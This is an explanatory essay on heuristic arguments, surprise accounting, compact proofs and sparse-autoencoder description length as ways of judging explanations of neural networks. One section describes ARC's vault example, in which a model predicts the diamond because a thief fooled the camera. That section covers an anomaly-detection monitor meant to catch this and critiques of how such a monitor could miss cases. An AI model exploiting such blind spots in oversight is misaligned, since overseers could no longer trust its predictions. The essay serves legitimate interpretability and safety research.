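The known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, from 5,239 pairs to 6,917 for N = 1,000,000. If we also allow for primes being more common among smaller numbers, we get about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

The same reasoning goes badly wrong for pairs of the form x and x + 1. Presuming independence, we again expect infinitely many pairs, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Parity doubled the estimate for twin primes, but here it multiplies the estimate by zero. (In Pollock's terms, it undercuts the multiplication and rebuts the conclusion as well.)

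Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in heuristic arguments. One comes from chance. For example, we would expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but it wouldn't be shocking to find none or several, and there are in fact four. The other comes from defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a connection we have overlooked. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, so we may have to withdraw even an estimate of 100%.

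Fermat's last theorem illustrates both kinds. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Since Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, we can compare the heuristic estimates with the truth. For n = 4, the estimated probability that a solution exists changes like this:

| What someone points out | Estimated probability of a solution |
| --- | --- |
| How common fourth powers are | 2.8% |
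| There is no solution in which the larger of a and b is 6 | 2.3% |
| A solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers both cluster at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The last two observations are correct, but they moved the estimate away from the truth, which is that no solution exists.

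For n = 3, the basic estimate gives infinitely many solutions but very few small ones, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But algebra shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

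Such dramatic reversals seem to be rare. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. By the basic heuristic argument, there should be infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### How much further arguments can help

In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) gives an example in which the corrections are enormous. In a completed Sudoku grid, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. To estimate the number of such grids, we can start with the 9⁸¹ ways to write digits in the 81 squares. A randomly filled row, column or box is correct with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 1 in 1,068, so treating all 27 requirements as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids.

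Wu improves on this by starting from grids in which all the boxes are correct, which gives about 15,000. If three boxes in a row are correct, each digit appears in them three times, so if the top two rows running through them are correct, the third must be too. The same is true of columns, so we can drop six of the 18 remaining requirements, and the estimate rises to about 3 × 10¹⁹. We can also count exactly how often all the rows are correct when the boxes are, and assume only that, once the boxes are correct, having correct rows doesn't change the chance that the columns are correct. This gives 6.66 × 10²¹, and the true number is 6.67 × 10²¹.

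Christiano and colleagues suggest a simpler test using Boolean circuits, in which signals of 0 or 1 pass through logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random.

One example is a circuit with three inputs that ends with an XOR gate fed by two AND gates. Each AND gate outputs 1 with a probability of 3/8. If the AND gates were independent, the probability that exactly one outputs 1, making the circuit output 1, would be 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But they share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates would. The circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8, or 25%.

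It may take several observations to get from 30/64 to 2/8. Suppose the input that both AND gates share is "z₁ XOR z₃", and that their other inputs are "z₁ OR z₂" and "z₂ OR z₃". This wiring fits all the figures above. We could then correct the estimate in three steps:

1. The AND gates can differ only if the shared XOR gate outputs 1 and the OR gates differ. Presuming independence, the probability is 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%.
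2. The OR gates share z₂, so they differ only when z₂ is 0 and z₁ and z₃ are different. That has a probability of 1/4 rather than 3/8, which lowers the estimate to 12.5%.
3. Whenever z₁ and z₃ are different, the shared XOR gate outputs 1, so we shouldn't have multiplied by 1/2. The estimate is now 25%, which is correct.

The second step is perfectly valid, yet it doubled the error, from about 6 percentage points to 12.5.

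### Valid arguments that mislead

Christiano and colleagues don't expect every argument to make an estimate more accurate, even with an ideal method of estimation. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we have no idea which. Our estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, so we raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased our error from 1 to 2.

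We were still right to change our estimate. Given that A = 1, there are four equally likely combinations of B and C, and the new estimate is closer to the truth in three of them. The average squared error falls from 3 to 2. The new estimate is worse only when B and C are both −1, and we can't make an exception for that case without already knowing B and C.

An argument that helps on average may not help when someone chooses it to mislead. For example, a sum of 60 terms equal to +1 and 40 terms equal to −1 has a total of 20. If someone proves the value of each negative term and doesn't mention the others, our estimate falls from 0 to −40. Our error triples from 20 to 60, even though everything we learned is true.

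Christiano and colleagues show in an appendix that a debate can also mislead, even when both sides get equal turns. In a small version of their example, each term in a sum has a one in three chance of being 2 and a two in three chance of being −1, so we estimate any term we haven't seen as 0. Suppose there are 100 terms of 2 and 200 of −1, for a total of 0. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one, and they take turns proving the value of one term. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, because each 2 moves it twice as far as each −1. The estimate returns to 0 only if the low side gets another 100 turns. In the infinite sum that they describe, the low side never catches up, and the estimate grows without limit.

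Even when the answer is known to lie within certain limits, further arguments may never settle the estimate. One can construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but for which a clever selection of arguments can make the estimate swing forever between nearly −1 and nearly 1.

To deal with cherry-picked arguments, we would have to consider why someone showed us these arguments rather than others, and a method that uses only the arguments' content can't do that. Christiano and colleagues think the worst problems affect only badly behaved quantities, and that an estimate is still reasonable if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They haven't proved that the problems are this limited, and they say the whole project would be in doubt if they weren't.

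### Proofs that explain badly

So far, we have judged arguments by how accurate their estimates are, but an accurate estimate needn't explain anything. If we run a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time, we have excellent evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, but we don't know why. We would get the same evidence even if the wiring were too scrambled for anyone to understand.

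Christiano and colleagues distinguish inductive arguments, which generalize from samples, from deductive ones, which start from how the circuit works. They are mainly interested in deductive estimates because they hope these will show why something is true. Wu describes how little samples would change such an estimate. A circuit with 20 inputs has about a million possible input combinations. If 100 sampled combinations all give an output of 1, a statistician would conclude that the circuit almost always outputs 1. A purely deductive estimate would rise only from 50% to 50.005%, because we have worked out only 100 cases and nobody has pointed out any connection with the rest. Nobody should bet on that figure, because it measures how much of the circuit's behaviour we have accounted for, not how confident we should be.

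Deduction isn't enough for a good explanation. If a circuit outputs 1 for every input, we can always prove it by checking each input. Christiano and colleagues accept that this proof is an explanation but consider it a bad one. For a circuit with eight input bits, the proof has 256 cases, and after reading it we are as surprised that all 256 checks succeeded as we were that all 256 outputs are 1.

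They tentatively suggest measuring the quality of an explanation by

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|.

Here φ is the phenomenon, π is the explanation, |π| is its length, and Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of the phenomenon in light of the explanation. Suppose we take logarithms to base 2 and count each case checked as one unit of length. Checking all the cases makes the phenomenon certain, so it scores log 1 − 256 = −256. An empty explanation has no length but leaves the probability at 2⁻²⁵⁶, so it also scores −256. A proof 20 units long would score −20.

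This resembles the way Bayesians score a hypothesis, by adding the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. But Christiano and colleagues think the formula is unreasonable as it stands, because length is a poor measure of surprise. A short argument that depends on a remarkable coincidence is more surprising than a long, routine calculation that contains none. They expect a more sophisticated formula of this kind could work.

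### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* replaces the length of an explanation with its surprise. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation, and a lower total means a better explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing the way someone called it.

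The worked example is a circuit with eight inputs. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE. A final gate combines the two halves. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Probability of TRUE for each input | Surprise that remains | Total |
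| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 75% | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 bits | 78.125% | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 23 bits |

At first, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 outputs of TRUE amount to 256 bits of surprise. It takes one bit to specify that the final gate is an OR, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

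Next, we compare the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair of corresponding places has a NOT gate. In every later layer, the two halves match. Comparing all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. Corresponding signals in the two halves therefore start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. We haven't yet noticed how the AND and OR gates are arranged, so we treat them as random, and the correlation halves at each layer. By the final gate it is −1/8, which makes it slightly less likely that both halves are FALSE.

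Finally, we notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes seven bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, which removes the remaining surprise.

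The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to describe and saved only 15.08. On its own it was hardly worth mentioning, but the final step wouldn't work without it. So we can misjudge a detail if we consider only how much it improves the explanation so far.

ARC also suggests deciding when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the phenomenon. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made a negated copy of it for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. A random circuit of the same shape would have all 23 features about once in 8 million tries. Barring a fluke, there should be no deeper pattern to find.

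Under this method, an irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse. Suppose we add, truthfully, that the first gate in the top half is an AND. This adds one bit and removes none, so the total rises to 24. That seems to support Strevens against Bradley, and it doesn't depend on how much a reader can take in. But Bradley could object that the extra bit isn't a coincidence in need of explanation, since the circuit would have worked just as well with an OR gate there and an AND gate opposite. The detail makes the explanation worse because of how the method counts bits, and someone would still have to argue that this is the right way to count.

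Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, which statisticians use to choose between models of some data. They prefer the model with the smallest total of its own length and the length of the data described using it. But if the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, the best model by minimum description length ignores the inputs and always outputs TRUE. This describes the data perfectly but doesn't explain why our complicated circuit outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting instead keeps the circuit fixed and compares explanations of its behavior.

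The number of bits also depends on what we assume. We get 23 bits by assuming that AND and OR gates were equally likely and that the tree-like layout and shared inputs add no bits. For a circuit that someone designed or trained, it is much less clear which alternatives to treat as equally likely, and there is no agreed rule for deciding.

### The search for a general method

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this into an algorithm called a heuristic estimator. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and return a best estimate of its value based on those arguments. The estimator would give an answer at every stage, whereas a proof checker accepts or rejects a finished proof.

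Neural networks are the main reason for wanting arguments that can be overturned. A researcher may find that one unit in an image-recognition network responds to curves and passes its signal to another curve detector. To prove anything about the second unit, she would have to rule out every other unit that might cancel the signal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks this standard is too strict for large networks, and would rather presume that no unit cancels the signal until someone points one out.

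The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and it should never contradict a proof it has been given. According to the paper, no known estimator had all six. The best one it offers lacks only the last of these properties, so it can contradict a proof. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. We have no information about how X and Z are related, so we presume a correlation of 0. The estimator then puts the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² at 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative.

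We were right about the correlations we knew, but X and Z both follow Y closely, so they can't be unrelated. A better default for their correlation would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. The paper had no efficient way to choose good defaults for more complicated relationships.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before calculating any of them, we should expect an average digit of 4.5, so our estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is 78.

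At no point could we have known which way the next digit would move the estimate, or we should have moved it already. If G is the estimator, Π a set of arguments and Π′ some of those arguments, the requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Our best guess about what we will think after seeing more arguments should be what we think now. A stronger version, error orthogonality, adds that our estimates of other quantities shouldn't help us predict the error in our current estimate either.

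This shows why selected arguments are dangerous. The first digit moved the estimate slightly further from 78 only by bad luck. But if we knew someone was showing us only digits above 4, we could predict that the next one would raise the estimate, and the requirement would fail.

It has proved difficult to use the requirement to find an estimator. A program could satisfy it by treating questions about its own future estimates as a special case, without estimating anything else sensibly. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried a more objective test, which is that the errors should average out to zero over many similar problems and should not be correlated with certain simple predictors. They tried it on two problems:

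- For the average product of several related bell-curve variables, they showed that computing an accurate estimate of a simple (linear) form is #P-hard, which means that nobody expects to find a fast way to do it.
- For the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries, they found an estimator that passed the test but sometimes gave negative answers when every entry was positive. A more natural estimator avoided this but failed the test.

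They concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed.

Wu treats the universal estimator as an aspiration and builds specialized ones for neural networks. These alternate between exact calculation and simplification. For example, we can describe the activity in one layer of a network with a multidimensional bell curve, calculate how the next layer would transform it, replace the result with the closest bell curve, and repeat. The simplification serves as a presumption of independence because it discards any relationships that a bell curve can't represent.

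The experiments had mixed results. In one, methods based on this approach estimated how often a small language model produces a very rare output. They did much better than ordinary random sampling but not as well as importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. In another experiment, Wu trained small networks on a simple algorithmic task. Training them to maximize an estimate of their accuracy often worked better than the standard method.

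Even a perfect estimator would be useful only if there were good arguments to give it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Wu checked that the first 100,000 digits of π include more odd digits than even ones, but a random sequence would do so about half the time, so this needs no explanation. A circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 inputs does need one. Eric Neyman has proposed a precise version of Gowers's principle in terms of computational complexity, but it is still a conjecture. If it is false, some networks may behave in regular ways that no short argument can explain.

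## Whether the full computation of a large model explains it

Even if no short argument explains how a neural network behaves, a very long one always exists, because we can write down everything the network computed. The computation is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. It then usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2 and the weights are 3 and −1, the total is −0.5, so the unit passes on 0. The numbers that units pass on are called activations. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developers want. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change.

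### The computational trace

Suppose a language model reads "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". One way to explain this is to give the computational trace, a list of every multiplication and addition that led from the input to the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this trace the "straightforward explanation" of what the network did.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by the mechanisms inside them. Some researchers in the field count such an explanation as valid if it is about the network itself, refers to things that exist in it, gives an unbroken chain of causes, and makes testable predictions. A trace of a model's full computation on an input meets all four conditions. It is even a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but these researchers don't think it is a good explanation.

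The obvious objection to using the full computation as an explanation is its length. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word). Someone checking one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to get through a single token. Railton and Bradley would say that this is a problem for the reader, not the explanation, so it matters whether the computation has other flaws as an explanation.

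Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by a list of virtues, which they take to be signs that an explanation is true. They drew the list from Bayesian statistics, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel's work on laws. These are some of the virtues, with their verdicts on the trace:

| Virtue | What it asks for | Does the trace have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
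| Accuracy | The explanation fits what we have observed | Yes |
| Power | It makes narrow predictions about single cases | Yes |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several observations together | No, it treats every input separately |
| Simplicity | It is short | No, it compresses nothing |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new observations | No |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse | No, slightly changing one weight rarely matters |
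| Lawfulness | It uses general principles | No |

Some of these verdicts are doubtful, because it is hard to see how the trace could be powerful without being fruitful. If it only records the computation for one input, we can't learn from it what the network does with other inputs, so it is neither fruitful nor very powerful. If it also includes all the weights and the rules for using them, we can use it to predict exactly what the network will do with any new input, which makes it extremely fruitful.

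Their formula for co-explanation has a problem too. It compares the probability of all the observations together with what we would get by multiplying their separate probabilities:

co-explanation = log [P(all the observations | E) / (P(first | E) × P(second | E) × ...)].

Suppose E is the explanation that a network has either learned to add or always gets sums wrong, with equal odds. Each of ten correct answers then has a probability of 1/2. The probability of all ten together is also 1/2, whereas it would be 1/1,024 if the answers were independent. With logarithms to base 2, E scores 9 bits. The trace scores 0 because it makes every answer certain. "The network always adds correctly" does too, so it also scores 0, even though it is the kind of unifying explanation that the formula should score highly.

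The case against the trace therefore rests mostly on simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi more or less accept this. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, but when they sum up their case they mention only the trace's lack of simplicity.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch thinks every detail of a good explanation is needed to account for the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, who has to visit the underworld every year. We could replace either goddess with another god and still predict one winter a year. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is harder to change. Without the tilt, it couldn't explain why Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

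Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E).

Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observations, and k(E) measures E's complexity, such as its length in bits. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. The formula has the same form as the one Christiano and colleagues suggested for heuristic arguments.

The score penalizes patches for single cases, but not detail in general. Suppose an explanation of how a network adds two-digit numbers predicts that it will output 72 for 27 + 45, but the network outputs 62. The explanation gave 62 a probability of about 1 in 1,000, which lowers its score by 10 bits. Adding the exception "except that it outputs 62 for 27 + 45" would recover those 10 bits of accuracy, but if the exception takes 30 bits to write down, the score falls by 20. Now suppose the network fails to carry the 1 whenever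 the last digits are 5 and 7. Adding this rule takes 60 bits, but it accounts for 50 mistakes in the data, so the score rises by 500 − 60 = 440.

They also adapt a separate measure from the philosopher Samuel Schindler for how ad hoc an added hypothesis H is: P(H) − P(H | E, B), where B is our background knowledge. If E is the claim that the network uses one routine for all digits, and E lowers the probability of a special exception for 27 + 45 from 5% to 1%, the exception scores 0.04. But an added hypothesis unrelated to E scores 0, even though people would usually call it ad hoc too.

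The trace is easy to vary, as measured by the hv score. Developers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the description's length and barely affects the output. But being hard to vary doesn't guarantee that an explanation is good, because the score covers only small edits. In ARC's circuit with eight inputs, the pattern of NOT gates saved only slightly more bits than it took to describe. If it had saved slightly fewer, someone who accepted only immediate improvements would have stopped before reaching the best explanation.

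### Do we already understand the mechanism?

All of this assumes that networks still need explaining. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say that nobody knows how these systems work. In their view, the engineers who designed and built the networks know what they are for and what their mathematical task is, which is to turn inputs into the desired outputs. Each unit does much the same as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, and Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one unit shouldn't mean understanding thousands. They argue that the part we don't understand is the data the network has stored. They also suspect that talk of mystery helps companies sell their products.

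Unpredictable behaviour doesn't make a system mysterious. Physicists can't predict a double pendulum for long, but they know how it works. With a neural network, anyone who has the weights can predict the output exactly by running it, but they often can't say which features of the input mattered, or what the network will do with kinds of input that nobody has tried.

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information: what it is supposed to do, what algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) agrees that we know essentially everything about the lowest level. Guest's list covers that level and the top one, but not the algorithm. A network that adds numbers might carry digits or might have memorized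 a table of sums. Its purpose and the kind of units it has would be the same either way, but its answers would differ for sums that weren't in the table.

Understanding one unit doesn't show which algorithm a thousand units carry out. A single logistic unit can't compute XOR, whatever its weights are, but three units together can. Calling the network a store of compressed data doesn't identify the algorithm either, because carrying digits and memorizing a table are both ways to compress a long list of sums.

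Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but nobody they know feels they understand how such a network does it. They conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through their learning rules. In Siegel and Craver's terms, an explanation based on those rules is etiological, and it does not explain how the trained network works.

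The disagreement is partly about the word "understanding", which Guest and colleagues themselves complain isn't a technical term here. Engineers can say what kind of machine a network is, but if we ask why this network wrote "Paris" rather than "Lyon", the known mechanism only gives us a way to produce the trace of the computation.

### Compression, and what it leaves out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think we understand something when we can compress it, by finding regularities that let us describe it more briefly and predict new cases. A network that has learned general rules has such regularities inside it, while one that has memorized random answers may not. An article in The Transmitter, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, makes a similar point about astronomy. It argues that Newton hardly improved on the accuracy of Ptolemy's ancient model of the planets, but that he replaced a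 pile of circles upon circles with one law that also covered apples and tides. (That is unfair to Kepler, whose tables were far more accurate than the older ones, but it is true that nobody values Newton's law only for its predictions.)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for compressions that help people understand, since compression alone doesn't guarantee this. A zip file, for example, is no easier to understand than the original document. They also require explanations to be faithful, meaning that the steps in the explanation should match the network's activations layer by layer. An explanation that only gives the same final outputs could describe a different algorithm. Faithfulness can't be the only requirement, because the trace of the full computation is perfectly faithful.

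The right amount of compression depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a cruder explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe, just as Smith needed to know the number of cigarettes only at some premiums. The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob holds that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

The programme relies on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its weaker form is that people could understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems, given good explanations and enough help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for the conjecture. If networks rely heavily on concepts that no human could learn, a short, readable and faithful explanation may not exist.

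### Explanations that only algorithms can use

ARC's plan doesn't depend on this conjecture. ARC accepts that an explanation of a large network may be about as large as the network, and that people may never read it, as long as one algorithm can find the explanation and another can use it.

One use is to notice when a network gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason. In an example that ARC often uses, an AI guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. During training, it predicts that the camera will show the diamond whenever the diamond is going to stay where it is. Later, it makes the same prediction because a thief is about to put a photograph in front of the lens. The plan has three steps:

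1. During training, an algorithm finds an explanation of why the network predicts a picture of the diamond.
2. For each new input, another algorithm checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.
3. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm.

An alarm based on the full computation would never go off, because the trace for the thief's photograph accounts for the prediction as completely as the earlier traces accounted for theirs. ARC therefore needs to leave out some detail even though no human will read the result, which is one reason it tries to measure surprise in bits.

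David Matolcsi criticized the plan in a 2025 series of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He saw obstacles to finding the explanations, to using them to detect anomalies, and to using them to estimate how often a network will do something rare.

One difficulty is that developers won't look for the explanation if finding it costs much more than training the network. Another is that part of what makes a network successful lies outside it. An argument about the weights may show that the network will write "Paris", but it can't show that this is a good prediction without assuming that people usually write "Paris" there. Every new input also differs from the training data in some way. If the algorithm treats each difference as a new reason for the output, it will constantly raise false alarms, and if it is too tolerant, it will miss the cases it is meant to catch.

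People would also have to trust an explanation they couldn't check themselves. In 2016, three computer scientists produced a proof about Pythagorean triples that took up about 200 terabytes. Nobody has read it, but people can trust it because they can understand the much smaller program that checks it. ARC would need a similar way to check arguments that aren't proofs, and it doesn't yet have a general method for judging them.

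The Pythagorean proof established that the theorem was true but gave people little idea why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about a future in which people depend on knowledge that no human understands. A working alarm would protect the diamond, but it wouldn't ease that worry.

### Compact proofs

Researchers who want shorter explanations need a way to decide whether a detail is worth its length. One way is to turn the explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. A program calculates this minimum from the weights and the explanation. A good explanation gives a high minimum after a short calculation.

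Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained 151 of them from different random starting points to pick out the largest number in a short sequence, and wrote 102 proof strategies.

With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and amounts to collecting all the traces. For sequences of ten, the same proof would need more than 10¹⁸ runs.

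The better strategies used what the researchers had learned about how the network works. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that got the most attention. So instead of considering every sequence, a proof can work out the worst case for each combination of the largest number, one smaller number and the number at the end of the sequence, which affects how the network spreads its attention. That leaves on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, combinations, however long the sequence is.

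Even shorter proofs replaced the network's table of attention scores with a simple pattern, roughly that bigger numbers get more attention. The real scores differed slightly from this pattern, in ways that no one could describe briefly. To keep the guarantee, the proof had to assume each difference did as much harm as possible. These worst cases added up, so the shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees. More faithful explanations generally led to better guarantees for the same amount of work.

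This method guards against irrelevant detail and false explanations. An irrelevant sentence about frontal lobes might raise a reader's opinion of an explanation, but an irrelevant detail in a proof adds to the calculation without improving the guarantee. Because the proof has to be valid, a false explanation can't produce a guarantee that is untrue of the network. The drawback is that the method assumes the worst case for every unexplained difference. ARC's heuristic arguments would instead presume that such differences mostly cancel out, which gives better estimates but no guarantee.

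Compact proofs have helped to settle one dispute. Two teams studied networks that learned to combine reorderings of a set of objects, and reached explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as inconsistent with each other. Wilson Wu and colleagues then found further structure in such networks. For reorderings of five objects, they used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time brute force takes. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

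These networks are still tiny. Five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, so brute force takes only 14,400 runs. Others have extended the approach to part of a network that does modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. But in 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described getting informative guarantees for much larger models as an open problem. Large networks store many concepts in overlapping sets of units, which creates more of the patternless differences that weakened the short proofs.

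### Charging for features

Work on sparse autoencoders offers a second way to measure how much detail counts against an explanation. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of features, each a pattern across many units, and represents the activations at any moment as a sum of a few of these patterns. Researchers usually want a dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately and is sparse, meaning that few features are active at once.

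Larger dictionaries do better by this standard, but they tend to split features. A small dictionary might have one feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for robins, gulls and owls. Splitting can improve the explanation, but it scores better on sparsity even when it doesn't. The sparsest possible dictionary would just be a copy of the data, with one entry for every recorded set of activations, and it would reconstruct each set perfectly with a single active feature.

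In 2024 Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed counting bits instead of active features. To describe some activations, we have to say which features are active and how strongly. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits. If we use another 8 bits for its strength, 50 active features take 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so for equally accurate reconstruction, it shortens the description only if the number of active features falls to 47 or fewer.

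A full count also includes the bits needed for the dictionary. Suppose a network represents 100 colours and 100 shapes, in any combination, and each dictionary entry takes 8,000 bits. The table leaves out feature strengths and divides the dictionary's bits among a million sets of activations.

| | Colours and shapes separately | One feature for each combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the dictionary | 200 | 10,000 |
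| Features active at once | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to say which are active | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Each description's share of the dictionary | 1.6 bits | 80 bits |
| Total | 14.9 bits | 93.3 bits |

A dictionary of the 10,000 combinations gives sparser descriptions, but one of the 200 separate features takes fewer bits. The shorter dictionary seems better, because someone who has it knows that a red square and a red circle have something in common. If some combinations were much more frequent than others, as yellow crescents are among pictures of fruit, it could be worth giving the frequent ones their own features.

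Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. The shortest descriptions used features that represented substantial pen strokes, rather than whole memorized digits or tiny fragments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that measuring description length in bits, instead of measuring sparsity, prevents unwanted feature splitting and gives researchers a principled way to choose a dictionary's size.

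But the penalty gets weaker as the data grow. With a billion sets of activations instead of a million, the dictionaries would add only 0.0016 and 0.08 bits to each description, so the penalty would barely distinguish them. A dictionary can also offset the bits it adds by shortening the description of activations that hardly affect what the network does. Its features then help explain those activations but not the network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as an open question how to ensure that features matter to the model's behaviour.

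### A short manual for a large model

To see why it matters how heavily detail counts against an explanation, suppose a language model has 100 billion weights and a loss of 2 nats per token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2 nats means a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Suppose also that someone has written a 300-kilobyte manual, about as long as a short novel, on how the model works, and that anyone who applied the manual alone to a text would get a loss of 2.5 nats, or a typical probability of about 8%. Nobody has yet written a manual that comes close to this.

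The percentage of the model that the manual explains depends on the baseline. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and the manual achieves 94% of the improvement from there to the model's loss of 2. If we start from a crude model with a loss of 3, the manual achieves only 50%.

The hv score avoids this problem by comparing the manual with the weights directly. At 16 bits each, the weights take 1.6 trillion bits, while the manual takes 2.4 million. The manual's extra half nat is about 0.72 bits per token. Each total in the table is the length of a description plus the bits it leaves unexplained, so a smaller total means a better score.

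| Amount of text | Manual | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | 6 million bits | 1.6 trillion bits |
| 1 billion tokens | 3.6 billion bits | 1.6 trillion bits |
| 10 trillion tokens | 36 trillion bits | 30 trillion bits |

The manual scores much better than the weights on small amounts of text, but the weights score better beyond about 2.2 trillion tokens. Developers train large models on more text than that, so on the model's own training data the score would rank the complete list of weights above the manual, even though the list wouldn't help anyone understand the model better. Rejecting the trace on principle, and not just for small amounts of data, requires more than this formula.

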